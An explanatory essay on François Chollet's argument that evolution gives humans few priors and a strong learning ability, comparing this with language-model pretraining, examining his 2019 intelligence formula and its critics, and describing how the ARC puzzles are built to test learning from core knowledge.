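# François Chollet on what evolution gives humans, and how the ARC puzzles test it

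## What Chollet says evolution gives humans

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training. An algorithm called gradient descent adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers (its parameters, or weights). Each adjustment makes the model slightly better at predicting the next word in a vast body of text, and the algorithm makes an enormous number of them. Later, smaller stages turn the model into a usable assistant.

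People need far less data. A child who has met two dogs can usually recognize a third, and children learn to talk without first reading vast amounts of text. Researchers call this quality sample efficiency, meaning how few examples a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. One popular explanation for the human advantage is that the comparison leaves out evolution. Hundreds of millions of years of natural selection shaped the child's brain, so a fair count of its training data would include what its ancestors lived through. On this view, evolution is the human equivalent of pretraining, and childhood adds a small amount of training at the end.

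François Chollet, an AI researcher, created Keras, a widely used software library for building neural networks, and the ARC benchmarks, puzzles meant to test how well a person or a machine copes with an unfamiliar problem. He was working at Google when he set out his theory of intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that evolution gave humans a few basic assumptions and a strong ability to learn, and that people acquire most of the rest during their lives.

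### The case for evolution as pretraining

Jacob Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* begins with ways in which people and models seem to learn differently. Models have separate phases for training and use, while people do not. A model trains on several orders of magnitude more text than an equally fluent person ever sees. Adding a skill through more gradient descent takes a large dataset, whereas a person may need only one explanation. Training on a new skill can also wreck an old one, a failure known as catastrophic forgetting, while human skills only fade. Buckman argues that researchers who conclude from these differences that the technology is a dead end are comparing the wrong parts of the two processes.

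Buckman proposes that gradient descent corresponds to evolution, and that human learning corresponds to in-context learning, in which a finished model with frozen weights picks up a task from the instructions or examples in its prompt. With this pairing, most of the mismatches disappear. Evolution and pretraining are both slow, resource-intensive processes that compress a large body of information, with evolution storing billions of years of ancestral experience in DNA and pretraining storing human writing in weights. Human learning and in-context learning both happen in real time, on one brain or a fairly small number of processors. Buckman also links evolution to gradient descent mathematically. Under certain assumptions, the expected change in an inherited trait follows the gradient of fitness, the direction in which fitness rises fastest, so natural selection and gradient descent both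 proceed by small local improvements.

Others have also compared evolution to the training of a model. *A learned agent is not the same as a learning agent* matches DNA to a network's weights and evolution to its training. On this view, the fair test of a chatbot's own learning is how it uses the earlier parts of a long conversation. In *The Darwinian mind of the machine*, the linguists van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro describe language-model training as evolution at computational speed in an environment made of text.

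Chollet accepts that a newborn's brain is nothing like a network with random weights. A stronger claim is that DNA, like pretrained weights, carries a great deal of specific knowledge. Buckman acknowledges problems with this claim, since language models already have more parameters than human DNA has room for, and a model at the start of a conversation is far more capable than a baby. He allows that engineers may be packing more into the weights than biology packs into the genome.

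The analogy also doesn't explain why, even if evolution does account for the trillions of words in pretraining, a trained programmer can pick up a second programming language from one book or one colleague, while a pretrained model can need a great many examples before further training gives it a new skill. Buckman would presumably answer that further training is just more evolution, and that only learning from the prompt, or in-context learning, should count. His argument would then depend heavily on in-context learning, and Chollet disputes that it is learning at all.

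### Neither a blank slate nor a bundle of programs

In the 2019 paper, Chollet rejects two old views of the mind. The first, which he associates with evolutionary psychology and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, is that the mind is a collection of special-purpose programs that evolved to solve particular problems. The second is the philosopher John Locke's blank slate, which Alan Turing revived in 1950 when he compared a child's brain to a new notebook. Chollet thinks many AI researchers hold an updated version of the blank slate view, in which the mind starts as a randomly initialized neural network and learns from data, and he calls this a fallacy.

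Chollet agrees in part with each side. In his view, people acquire most of their skills and knowledge after birth, and they can handle situations far beyond those that shaped their ancestors. But they also start life with priors, which are knowledge or assumptions that a learner has before encountering a task. Chollet distinguishes three kinds.

Low-level priors concern the body and the senses, such as the vestibulo-ocular reflex, which keeps the gaze steady when the head turns. Meta-learning priors are inborn assumptions about how to learn, for instance that information is modular and hierarchical, or that causes precede effects and things move continuously through space and time. High-level knowledge priors concern the outside world. They cover what counts as an object, how to find one's way around, and the expectation that some things act on purpose. Chollet concedes in a footnote that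 the categories overlap. The brain's machinery for two-dimensional navigation could count as either a high-level knowledge prior or a meta-learning prior.

The distinction matters to the argument over pretraining because Chollet treats knowledge priors and meta-learning priors differently. Knowledge priors give a learner a head start, so a fair comparison between two learners has to account for them. Meta-learning priors, he writes, *are* intelligence, which he defines as efficiency in turning priors and experience into new skill. So if evolution mainly gave humans a good way of learning, it gave them the intelligence he wants to measure.

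For the content of the knowledge priors he turns to core knowledge, a theory from developmental psychology which holds that humans are born with a few basic systems of expectation. There are four:

- Objects and elementary physics. Things hold together as bounded wholes, do not pop in and out of existence, and affect one another only by contact.
- Agents and goals. Some things have intentions and pursue them efficiently, so that when one moving shape follows another, an observer sees a chase.
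- Number. People have an abstract sense of small quantities, which works across the senses and supports simple adding, subtracting and comparing.
- Geometry and topology. This covers distance, orientation, and whether one thing is inside another.

Chollet acknowledges that psychologists have not settled the exact list, but he considers the theory credible enough to build a test on. The ARC puzzles draw on these four systems.

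Chollet uses the No Free Lunch theorem to explain why built-in assumptions speed up learning. According to this result about search and optimization, any two algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem, with each problem equally likely. For example, suppose a learner has seen the digits 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and must guess the next one. Two seven-digit strings of zeros and ones begin that way, one ending in 0 and the other in 1. If all strings are equally likely, each ending has a probability of one half, and no method of guessing does better than a coin flip. Guessing 0 is better only if patterns tend to continue, and the learner has to assume that before it can learn anything from the data.

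Human performance is uneven in ways that reflect such assumptions. A learner with no built-in leanings would not show the same pattern. In Chollet's example, people shown a few cities on a flat map quickly find a tour close to the shortest, apparently by eye. When asked for the *longest* tour, they do worse than one of the simplest rules, which is to keep going to the farthest city. People are also very good at fitting shapes together in two dimensions, weaker in three and helpless in four.

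All this shows that fast learning needs priors, but not that the human set of priors is small, or even that it is inborn, since a language model gets many useful assumptions from text. Chollet makes a separate argument about the size of the human set in a footnote.

In footnote 8 of the paper, Chollet describes natural evolution as an "extremely low-bandwidth, highly selective" channel from the environment into the genetic code. A fact gets through only if it affects survival or reproduction and stays true long enough for selection to act on it. The fact that objects persist meets both conditions, and whatever helps an animal tell a predator from a bush probably does too. The rules of chess meet neither, and Chollet says elsewhere in the paper that nobody is born knowing chess or with a specific predisposition for it. He concludes that humans are unlikely to have inherited much uniquely human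 knowledge, and that core knowledge should be ancient and mostly shared with other species, especially other primates.

Chollet's argument about what evolution can transmit is good, but it is less rigorous about how much. He doesn't estimate the bandwidth, and even at a low bandwidth, evolution may transmit a fair amount over hundreds of millions of years.

### Insects, Lego cars and days no ancestor lived

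Chollet returned to the subject in two podcast interviews in June 2024. In the first, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, Dwarkesh Patel asked him why a model that has seen nearly everything should need to handle anything new. Chollet replied that many insects run on behavioral programs written into their genes and the wiring of their nervous systems, and get through life very well without learning. He said evolution would have found the ideal fixed program for humans too, and hard-coded it, if their environment had been as predictable, but the human world keeps changing. "We are born with extremely little knowledge about the world," he said, and with the ability to learn very efficiently.

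Later in the same conversation, Chollet said that today differs in important ways from every day a person or their ancestors have lived before. People function anyway, so he reasoned that they must be drawing on something besides responses stored from their own past or inherited from their ancestors.

The claim about insects is oversimplified, since honeybees, for example, learn where the good flowers are, but the argument depends little on that claim. The argument is strong against the idea that people inherit their skills. It is weaker against the idea that they inherit a lot of knowledge *plus* a means of adapting it, which is closer to Buckman's view. It also suggests a different comparison from Buckman's. If pretraining fills a system with ready responses, as Chollet held in 2024, its closest biological counterpart is an insect's inherited program, though Chollet did not draw that inference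 himself.

Chollet told the physicist Sean Carroll, host of the Mindscape podcast, that some knowledge is hard-coded in the genes but that people rely mostly on experience to face each new day. His example was his three-year-old son, who had seen perhaps five Lego cars and handled fewer than a thousand bricks in his life, and who was building cars of his own design with a toy his distant ancestors never had. A defender of the pretraining analogy can reply that a language model can also do tasks absent from its training text when given a few examples in the prompt. Chollet, speaking about the models of mid-2024, told Carroll that this is a misconception, because the model retrieves a stored procedure, or a blend of several, and fits it to the new case. This may be his main disagreement with Buckman.

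Chollet did not say outright in either interview whether evolution is pretraining, although Patel gave him chances to. When Patel said that human ancestors had billions of years to learn spatial patterns that models were only starting to see, Chollet talked about the puzzles, whose small grids a language model can easily read. When Patel suggested that training on human output might build the same circuits as life in the ancestral environment, Chollet said that it was "a matter of degree" and moved on to novelty. That he rejects the analogy is a fairly safe inference from his other arguments.

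Two further remarks support it. Chollet told Patel that differences in intelligence between people are mostly genetic, and took this to mean that a mind needs a better algorithm and not just more training data. The genetics are contested, and differences between people are weak evidence about what all people share, but the remark shows that he thinks genes affect the algorithm. What he told Carroll supports it more directly. He called intelligence "the answer to a question posed by nature", the product of an evolutionary search, and explained why running that search again would waste computing power. He compared it to neural architecture search, a machine-learning method that looks for a better network design by trying out many.

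The 2019 paper presents core knowledge as innate, written into human DNA. In 2024, Chollet told Patel that people are born with some of it but acquire most of it through experience in their first three or four years. On this later view, humans inherit less than the paper implied, and part of what it counted as a prior is experience.

Other scientists who take innate structure seriously divide the innate from the learned differently. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues in lecture slides that the brain comes "mostly prepackaged" and that natural intelligence relies on innate strategies. His evidence includes a patch of human cortex specialized for faces, and Koko the gorilla, who learned about a thousand signs but no syntax. But he also holds that other animals learn about as well as people do, and that people have better priors because culture passes them on, so on this account much of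 the specifically human advantage does not come through DNA either.

### What fits into a genome

Critics of the pretraining analogy often argue from the size of the human genome. Chollet does not make this argument, though it supports the same conclusion as his footnote. The genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, so it carries at most 2 bits, for a total of 6.2 billion bits, or roughly 775 megabytes. A common estimate for the brain is 100 trillion synapses, the connections whose strengths change as a person learns. Even if the genome did nothing but describe synapses, it would have one bit for every 16,000 of them, or one for every 1,600 using Patel's lowest figure in the interview, 10 trillion. A language model with 100 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up 200 gigabytes, about 260 times the size of the genome.

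The calculation shows that nobody inherits a table of synaptic strengths the way a chatbot starts a conversation with a table of weights. Beyond that, it proves less than it seems to, because a short code can specify a very capable learner. The program that defines a language model's architecture and training procedure may be only a few kilobytes long, and with enough data it produces those 200 gigabytes of weights. A reader commenting on Buckman's essay disputes the model's side of the comparison, arguing that current designs inflate the parameter count and that a model's working core is probably much smaller.

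But the point about short codes, when used to defend the analogy, also weakens it. If the genome is a compact recipe for a learner, then evolution looks less like pretraining and more like the work engineers do beforehand, when they choose an architecture, a learning rule and a signal of success. One such architecture is the convolutional network, which is designed for images. As Chollet explained to Carroll, it cuts a picture into small patches, examines each separately and merges the results in a hierarchy. If engineers train this network and one in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer on the same photographs, they will get very different models. But both networks start from random weights, so the choice of design, despite its huge effect, isn't pretraining.

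Chollet's meta-learning priors fit this description well, as do reflexes, which are fixed mechanisms more than pieces of knowledge, but his knowledge priors fit it badly. An expectation that objects persist is an assumption about the world. If newborns have it, evolution passed on some content along with the design, and the pretraining analogy is right to that extent. The remaining disagreement is over how much content evolution passed on, and there the size of the genome and the footnote's two conditions both support Chollet's position.

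### A simulation of evolved learning

In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Vazquez (2026) used small neural networks to test whether selection could produce a fast learner without also storing the skill. They treated a network's starting weights as its genes. In each generation, every network trained briefly on a task by gradient descent, and the program then scored it. The three best became candidate parents, and each child got one parent's weights from before the training, plus a little random noise. Nothing a parent learned reached its offspring, so selection rewarded a good starting point for learning.

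The combined method did not improve raw performance on either of two tasks, but on the second it produced networks that learned faster. The first task was to keep a pole upright on a moving cart for up to 1,000 time steps. Ordinary gradient descent and ordinary artificial evolution both reached the maximum, while networks from the combined method averaged about 5 steps after 2,000 generations, no better than untrained ones. The second task was to link items to their attributes (a canary can fly and sing), and 4,000 generations brought no improvement in raw performance. Midler and Vazquez then trained the evolved networks on this task until they mastered it. Networks that had evolved for 4,000 generations needed an average of 148 passes through the data, compared with 1,597 for networks with no evolutionary history.

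So a network can perform poorly at first and still learn about eleven times faster because of its ancestry. This is close to the kind of inheritance Chollet describes, but it differs in two ways. First, the evolved networks' ancestors had trained on the same task in every generation. With 100 networks per generation and 100 passes each, the lineage went through some 40 million passes so that its last member would need about 1,450 fewer. A supporter of the pretraining view could fairly say that the speed came from the ancestors' data. Second, the simulation passes on every weight in full, whereas the channel in Chollet's footnote is narrow. One reviewer for the journal *eLife* found this full inheritance implausible as a mechanism of evolution.

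The journal judged the study useful and its evidence "incomplete". One reviewer wanted a control in which a single network trains briefly, receives noise and trains again, to show whether selection contributed to the results. The other considered the method a rediscovery of earlier ones, in a line of research that goes back to 1987, and suspected that the results depend heavily on settings such as the length of each generation's training. The first reviewer also proposed a more realistic design, in which networks evolve on a range of survival tasks and the experimenters then measure how fast they learn a particular one. If the networks had not evolved on that task, the experiment would come close to Chollet's case of a day that no ancestor lived.

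## How the 2019 paper counts priors and experience

Anyone who claims that evolution gave humans little and that pretraining gives a model a lot needs a way to measure both. In the 2019 paper, Chollet proposes a formula that relates the skill a system reaches to what it knew beforehand and what it then learned.

### Why skill is a poor measure

AI researchers have mostly compared machines with people by skill, meaning how well each performs a given task, regardless of how it became able to. Chollet objects that developers can "buy" skill without making a system any better at learning. They can write their own knowledge into it, as IBM did with Deep Blue, the program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, or they can add data. In Chollet's extreme case, a developer fills a table with so many situations from a video game, each paired with a good move, that the program can play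 very well just by looking up the nearest one, though it would be useless at any other game.

Chollet's real-world example is OpenAI Five, which had the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice at the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

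Skill is better evidence of intelligence in a person than in a machine, because a person who plays chess well must have learned the game and could probably have learned others. Chollet thinks researchers are mistaken when they draw the same conclusion about a machine that acquired its skill in a different way. To measure how efficiently a system learns, rather than how skilled it is, he needs a common unit for knowledge, practice and novelty.

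### The length of a program as a unit

Chollet measures priors and experience using a unit from algorithmic information theory. The algorithmic complexity of a string of symbols x, written H(x), is the length of the shortest program that produces x on a fixed computer. A million zeros have very low complexity, because a one-line loop prints them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program that produces them is much shorter than one that lists them. H(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that produces x when y is available as input. H(x | y) is close to zero if y contains x, and about H(x) if y is irrelevant to x.

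A program is also a string, so one can measure the solution to a task in the same way. Let S be the shortest program that performs the task at the required level. Let I be the whole system before training on the task begins, including its learning procedure, and let T be the shortest program that handles all the training examples perfectly. Chollet then defines three quantities:

- Priors: P = [H(S) − H(S | I)] / H(S). This is the share of the solution that the system already contains.
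- Experience: E is a sum over the steps of training, divided by H(S). Each step adds the amount by which the new data shorten the description of S, given what the system knows at that point.
- Generalization difficulty: GD = H(S | T, I) / H(S). This is the share of the solution still missing when one has both the initial system and the simplest program that fits the training examples.

Chollet describes GD as the fraction that T and I *explain*, but his formula gives the fraction they leave unexplained. He must mean the formula, since he adds that GD is zero when the simplest program for the training examples also passes the test.

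He illustrates the idea with points on a line. Suppose the training examples are −0.75, labelled false, and 0.15, labelled true. One of the shortest programs that fits them answers "true" for any number above zero. It fails on a test point at −0.1, whose correct label is also true. A program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearer one gets the test point right, but it is longer. The shortest program that fits the training examples can leave out information needed for the test, and GD measures how much a solver has to add.

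Experience includes only information that is relevant to the task and new to the learner. If a fast learner gets everything it needs from the first ten steps of a hundred-step course, the other ninety don't count toward its experience. For a slow learner that needs all hundred steps, they all count.

In schematic form, a system's intelligence is the average, over a chosen range of tasks, of

skill × GD / (P + E).

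The full version also weights each task by its value and each possible course of training by its probability, so a system that succeeds only some of the time gets a lower score.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the shortest solution to a task is 1,000 bits long, and that skill and the value of the task are both 1. Given what a person knows at the start, specifying the solution takes another 700 bits, so P = 0.3. Practice supplies 200 bits of relevant new information, so E = 0.2. The person's starting knowledge and the simplest program for the practice examples together leave 500 bits missing, so GD = 0.5. The person scores 0.5 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 1.0. A model reaches the same skill, so it would tie with the person on a test of skill, but its weights contain most of the solution from the start, with P = 0.9, E = 0.05 and GD = 0.05. It scores 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.05.

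A high P lowers the score by raising the denominator and by limiting GD, which cannot exceed the share of the solution that the priors don't supply (apart from a small constant). With P at 0.9, the model could not have scored more than 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11, even with no practice.

### Evolution and pretraining in the formula

P depends only on the relevant information a system starts with, not on whether natural selection encoded it in DNA over hundreds of millions of years, an engineer typed it in, or gradient descent extracted it from trillions of words. Supporters of the pretraining analogy are therefore right that evolution should be counted, and it counts in the formula the same way pretraining does.

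P counts only the task-relevant knowledge that training leaves behind, not the years or words that went into it. It therefore doesn't directly measure the gap Patel describes in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), where he estimates that a person takes in about 200 million words by adulthood, while a leading model trains on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Chollet notes that irrelevant knowledge counts for almost nothing against a system, so a model isn't meaningfully penalized on a puzzle about colored squares for having read all of European history.

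Chollet's distinction must therefore depend on how much evolution and pretraining each supply, and of what kind. When the task is translating from French, a newborn starts with almost none of the solution, while a pretrained model starts with nearly all of it. The two might start much closer together on a task that needs only a grasp of objects and small numbers.

The result also depends on when the count begins, though Chollet does not discuss this consequence of his definitions. P can never be more than 1, but E has no upper limit, because the same hint counts again each time a slow learner fails to absorb it. If the count begins with a network's random weights, pretraining is experience, and a very inefficient pretraining run makes E enormous. If it begins with the pretrained model, only what the model learned counts, as part of P. Evolution would likewise count as experience if one treated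 a whole lineage as the learner. A fair comparison has to begin at the same point for humans and models, which is awkward with an educated adult because schooling is neither inborn nor part of the new task. Taken literally, the formula puts everything the adult already knows into P.

### When pretraining teaches a model to learn

The 2019 paper is inconsistent about meta-learning priors. In the text, Chollet counts them as intelligence rather than as a head start. But the initial system in his formula includes the learning procedure, so any part of that procedure that helps specify the solution raises P, the term for priors in the denominator. For example, an inborn assumption that effects follow causes would count toward P, as memorized answers do.

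The inconsistency may matter less in practice, because a better way of learning also reduces the experience a system needs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a system has P = 0.2, E = 0.6 and GD = 0.5, for a score of about 0.63. A better learning method raises P to 0.3 and lowers GD to 0.45, but cuts E to 0.2, so the score rises to 0.9. A general method can also reduce the experience needed on many tasks, whereas a memorized answer helps with only one. Pretraining that teaches a model how to learn can therefore raise its score overall, even if it also raises P and lowers GD.

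In a June 2024 interview, Chollet and Patel discussed whether pretraining teaches a model to learn efficiently. Google had given Gemini 1.5 a grammar book and a dictionary for a language that had fewer than 200 speakers and was not in the pretraining data, and the model could then translate into it. Patel said he could not have done the same with a Spanish dictionary, and he concluded that pretraining had made the model an efficient learner.

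Chollet answered that such a learner would also do well on ARC puzzles, which are much simpler, but the models of the time did badly on them. He added that models could decode a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places, when the shift was a common one such as three or five, but not when it was nine. When Patel asked again about the language, Chollet said he "would assume" that the model had found and reused a suitable template from its vast training data.

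That was a guess, and it is a bigger concession than it seems. A template for translating an unseen language would have to be something like "look up the words, then copy the pattern of a similar sentence". If that template works for any language, it is close to what the 2019 paper calls a meta-learning prior.

Later research on the language, Kalamang, supports part of each position. Shaw, Mee and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book*, report that Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 59.1 on a measure of overlap with reference translations, while a human linguist with the same kind of material scored 57.0. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, point out that the original test sets had only 50 short, easy sentences each. They also tested a cheaper version of Gemini separately on the grammar book's translated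 example sentences and its explanations. On a similar scale, translation into Kalamang scored 11.0 with no material, 22.6 with the explanations alone, 33.7 with the annotated example sentences and 34.4 with the whole book.

The model evidently learned far more from the examples than from the rules, which counts against the idea that it had studied the grammar as a linguist would. But it did learn something of an unfamiliar language from about 1,200 sentences, and that is still a gain under Chollet's template.

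In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether training can teach a way of learning. They gave small models prompts with dictionary entries, example sentences and, where available, passages of grammar. They trained one copy of each model to imitate correct translations and another by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out translations and is rewarded for closeness to the correct one. On languages from the training set, the imitation-trained copy of the model Qwen scored 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the copy trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.52. On five languages from unrelated families, reinforcement learning raised Qwen's average score from 0.18 to 0.27, while imitation lowered it to 0.09.

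One kind of training improved skill at particular languages, while the other, on the same material, improved the use of reference material. A score of 0.27 is low, and using a dictionary well is a narrower ability than the one Chollet has in mind. Still, these results make it hard to argue that training can only add knowledge.

### How much data each new skill takes

Patel had become more skeptical by 2026. Even if evolution accounts for all the data in pretraining, he argues, a model still needs far more examples and practice to learn each further skill than an educated person does. AI companies pay hundreds of experts per skill to write sample answers and grading guides, and a common training method has the model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times. In Chollet's terms, even if all of pretraining counts as priors (P), experience (E) remains high.

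In the 2026 LessWrong post *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, Samuel Knoche defends deep learning models by arguing that people look efficient mostly because they start with so much prior knowledge. His evidence includes a 2018 experiment in which researchers disguised the objects in a simple video game. Players finished the original game in less than two minutes but took more than twenty to finish the disguised version. Knoche says pretrained models also start with a lot of knowledge, and can often pick up a new notation from one example or use unfamiliar software after reading its manual once.

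Byrnes, who writes about the brain and AI, replied in the comments. He agrees that it is unfair to compare a teenager's thirty hours of driving practice with all the data behind a self-driving car, since the teenager has also lived for years. But he says that even with equal data, no known general learning algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos and books, and then learn to drive in thirty hours. If one could, he says, companies would have used it, because it would be far easier than what they do now. Knoche thinks the computers in cars are too small for such a system. He gives a 60 percent chance that a much larger version of an existing algorithm could match human drivers after about two years of varied driving, which is still far more than thirty hours, and he accepts that some ideas are missing.

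Size is another possible explanation, since larger models need less data to predict text equally well. In 2024 Chollet told Patel that larger models have more reusable building blocks, which help as long as the new material resembles the old. In 2026 Patel used a published formula for how prediction error falls with size and data to calculate that even an infinitely large model would reduce the data needed only about tenfold. A reader on the Dwarkesh Podcast site objected that next-word prediction is the wrong measure because people would do terribly at it. The reader suggested that models may already be more efficient than people at learning a language from a book in the prompt.

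Neither Patel nor his critics cite a study that measures, under equal conditions, how much experience people and models need to learn an extra skill. Both sides' examples can be true, since a model may learn quickly when the lesson fits in its prompt and resembles what it already knows, but slowly when the skill has to be trained into its weights. Chollet's formula averages over a chosen range of tasks, so the result would depend on how many tasks of each kind the range includes.

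### Can anyone calculate it?

The computer scientist Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, calls the mathematics in Chollet's definition "not even sound in a sense". The length of a program depends on the programming language. Theorists can often ignore this, because switching languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator between the languages. But Chollet divides one length by another, and the constant does not cancel. Gurevich imagines a task for which GD is 1 / 100, or 0.01. In a language where every length is a million greater, GD is 1,000,001 / 1,000,100, or almost 1. The same switch would reduce the model's P in the example above from 0.9 to less than 0.001.

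A million is an extreme choice, and Gurevich accepts that one could choose a single language with little built-in information. But Chollet told Patel that the programs that solve ARC puzzles are extremely simple, and for short programs even a modest constant can make a large difference.

A worse problem is that no program can compute algorithmic complexity, whichever language is chosen. Suppose a program of a few thousand bits could. A slightly longer program could use it to search all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. But the string's complexity could then be no more than the length of the program that printed it, which is only a few thousand bits. Gurevich adds that no computable function even stays within a fixed distance of the true value. The scores of 1.0 and 0.05 above therefore illustrate the definition, and nobody could obtain such numbers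 for a real person or model.

Gurevich does not think the approach depends on this mathematics, but he would keep it as inspiration. He likes the idea that intelligence shows in how efficiently a system learns skills, though he doubts that this covers everything people mean by the word. When he asked Leslie Valiant, a Turing Award winner, about Chollet's definition, Valiant wanted to know what real-world phenomenon it corresponds to. Chollet says in the paper that he is offering a useful definition, not the one true one. He also concedes that fully quantifying a system's prior knowledge would be impractical. He recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, by fixing a level of skill that all of them can reach and seeing which one reaches it with the least experience.

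## How ARC puzzles are built to need only innate knowledge

Since nobody can calculate how much knowledge a person or a model starts with, Chollet tried to hold that knowledge constant. With the 2019 paper, he published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1), a set of 1,000 puzzles that should require only core knowledge. If all test-takers already have that knowledge and see the same few examples, differences in their scores should reflect how well they learn.

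Chollet set aside 400 puzzles for training and 400 for public evaluation, and kept 200 private. Each puzzle has about three examples, each a pair of grids, an input and an output. The same unstated rule turns every input into its output. The solver gets a new input and has to choose the size of the output grid and fill in every cell. Grids range from a single cell to 30 by 30, in up to ten colors. The solver has three tries, and an answer is right only if every cell is correct. After each try, the solver learns only whether the answer was right.

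### One puzzle, step by step

*Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (Ahn, Do and colleagues, 2026) describes an ARC puzzle in which small groups of tiles turn green. A simplified version with invented grids might have two examples. The first input has three gray shapes on a black background: a square of four tiles, a pair and a single tile. In the output, the square stays gray, but the pair and the single tile turn green. The second input has a bar of three tiles, an L of five and a single tile, and only the single tile turns green.

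To solve the puzzle, a person first has to see shapes instead of separate cells, using the prior that touching cells of one color form an object. Every shape in the output has the same place and outline as one in the input, so the solver uses the prior that objects persist and takes it to be the same object in a new color.

The first example alone fits several rules, such as that only squares stay gray or that only the largest shape does. The second example rules out both, because the bar and the L stay gray although neither is a square and the bar is not the largest. Counting the tiles shows that shapes of one or two tiles change color and shapes of three or more do not. If the test input has a four-tile T and two pairs, the solver copies the grid, leaves the T gray and colors the pairs green.

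The examples don't show whether two tiles that touch only at a corner count as one shape. Chollet allows three tries partly because some puzzles are slightly ambiguous in this way.

### What each design choice controls

Chollet lists the priors that ARC assumes and shows how they appear in the grids:

- Objects. Cells form a shape if they touch or share a color. Shapes persist when noise or another shape covers part of them, and they affect one another by contact, as when a line bounces off an obstacle.
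- Goals. Nothing moves in an ARC grid, but the input and output can look like the start and end of a deliberate process, such as a line making its way around obstacles to a target. Chollet thinks this prior is useful but perhaps not strictly necessary.
- Numbers. Solvers count, compare, sort, add and subtract quantities up to about ten.
- Geometry. This includes lines, symmetry, rotation, changes of scale, copying, and being inside or outside a boundary.

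Three raters sorted the 75 training puzzles that Ahn and colleagues used, placing 31 under geometry and pattern, 20 under objects, 15 under numbers and 9 under goals.

Chollet published the list, so others can check what knowledge the test assumes. He says the assumptions behind IQ tests are never stated. He also excludes language, learned symbols such as arrows, acquired concepts such as "cat", and games like chess from the puzzles, because they could let people use knowledge that isn't on the list.

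Other design choices limit how much experience can help. Chollet made most of the puzzles by hand, because a developer could reverse-engineer a program that generated them all. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorizing the answer to one should not help with another. The private set of puzzles is meant to test what Chollet calls developer-aware generalization, which is success on tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen. If all the puzzles were public, developers could solve them and write the solutions into their programs.

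Chollet did not expect practice on the training set to help people, though he had not tested this. The study by Ahn and colleagues supports him. As participants worked through as many as 75 puzzles, they began drawing their answers sooner, but their accuracy fell slightly.

Chollet admits several weaknesses in ARC. He doesn't measure how far each puzzle goes beyond its examples, and he gives no evidence that ARC scores predict success at anything else. The puzzles may overlap enough to allow shortcuts, all-or-nothing scoring is crude, and ARC may not capture the innate priors well. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) notes that psychologists have since expanded core knowledge from four systems to six.

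Even an agreed list of innate priors would not settle whether the puzzles need only innate knowledge. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), which introduced a simpler set of puzzles sorted by concept, points out that recognizing an object in ARC can depend on context. The prior listed as "objects" therefore covers many abilities, some of which may have to be learned. *Fast and flexible* (2021), the first study of how people do on ARC, notes that a single, highly sophisticated person designed all the puzzles. What seemed elementary to Chollet may not be elementary to everyone.

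### Harder grids, then games

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop, has published two further versions. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) explain that information about the first version's private puzzles had begun to leak. Four competitions had used the same 100 private puzzles, and entrants had received some 10,000 scores on them, each of which revealed a little about what the puzzles contained.

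ARC-AGI-2 keeps the grids, the ten colors and the four kinds of prior, but solvers now get two tries instead of three. Its puzzles combine several rules, or apply one rule repeatedly so that each step depends on the last. In some, the solver has to work out what a symbol means. In one puzzle, the color of each rectangle with holes is the color to give shapes with the same number of holes. The puzzle defines the symbol, so nobody needs to know it in advance. But the idea that one thing can stand for another is not on the list of priors, and people may have learned some of their ease with it from maps, board games and reading.

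ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games on a 64 by 64 grid in 16 colors. Players get no instructions and have to work out by trial and error what the controls do and what counts as winning. In 2019 Chollet suggested letting solvers request new test inputs until they could answer reliably, and scoring them on how much feedback they needed. He considered this a more direct measure of intelligence. The games come closer to this because they count a player's actions.

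The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) lists the innate knowledge the puzzles can draw on: objects, geometry, agents and basic physics, including gravity, momentum and bouncing. The list leaves out counting. The paper also bans numbers, letters, recognizable pictures such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go" from the puzzles.

In the 2024 interview, Patel said he recognized the bouncing pattern partly because he had played arcade games like Pong. Chollet replied that he would "definitely" count bouncing as core knowledge. By then, he thought people learned most core knowledge after birth. The foundation's report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) likewise describes the priors as knowledge children acquire, typically before age four. By this account, the test requires knowledge that nearly everyone has by that age, which is a looser standard than innate knowledge.

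### How well adults do

Chollet's evidence in 2019 that people could solve ARC came from three people with high IQs. They worked without communicating, and every puzzle was solved by at least one of them. In 2024 he told Patel that any smart person should get 90 to 95 percent and that average people had scored about 85 percent. Patel suspected that average people would do worse. The published figure closest to Chollet's 85 percent was 83.8 percent, from *Fast and flexible*, but that study used only 40 puzzles from the training set.

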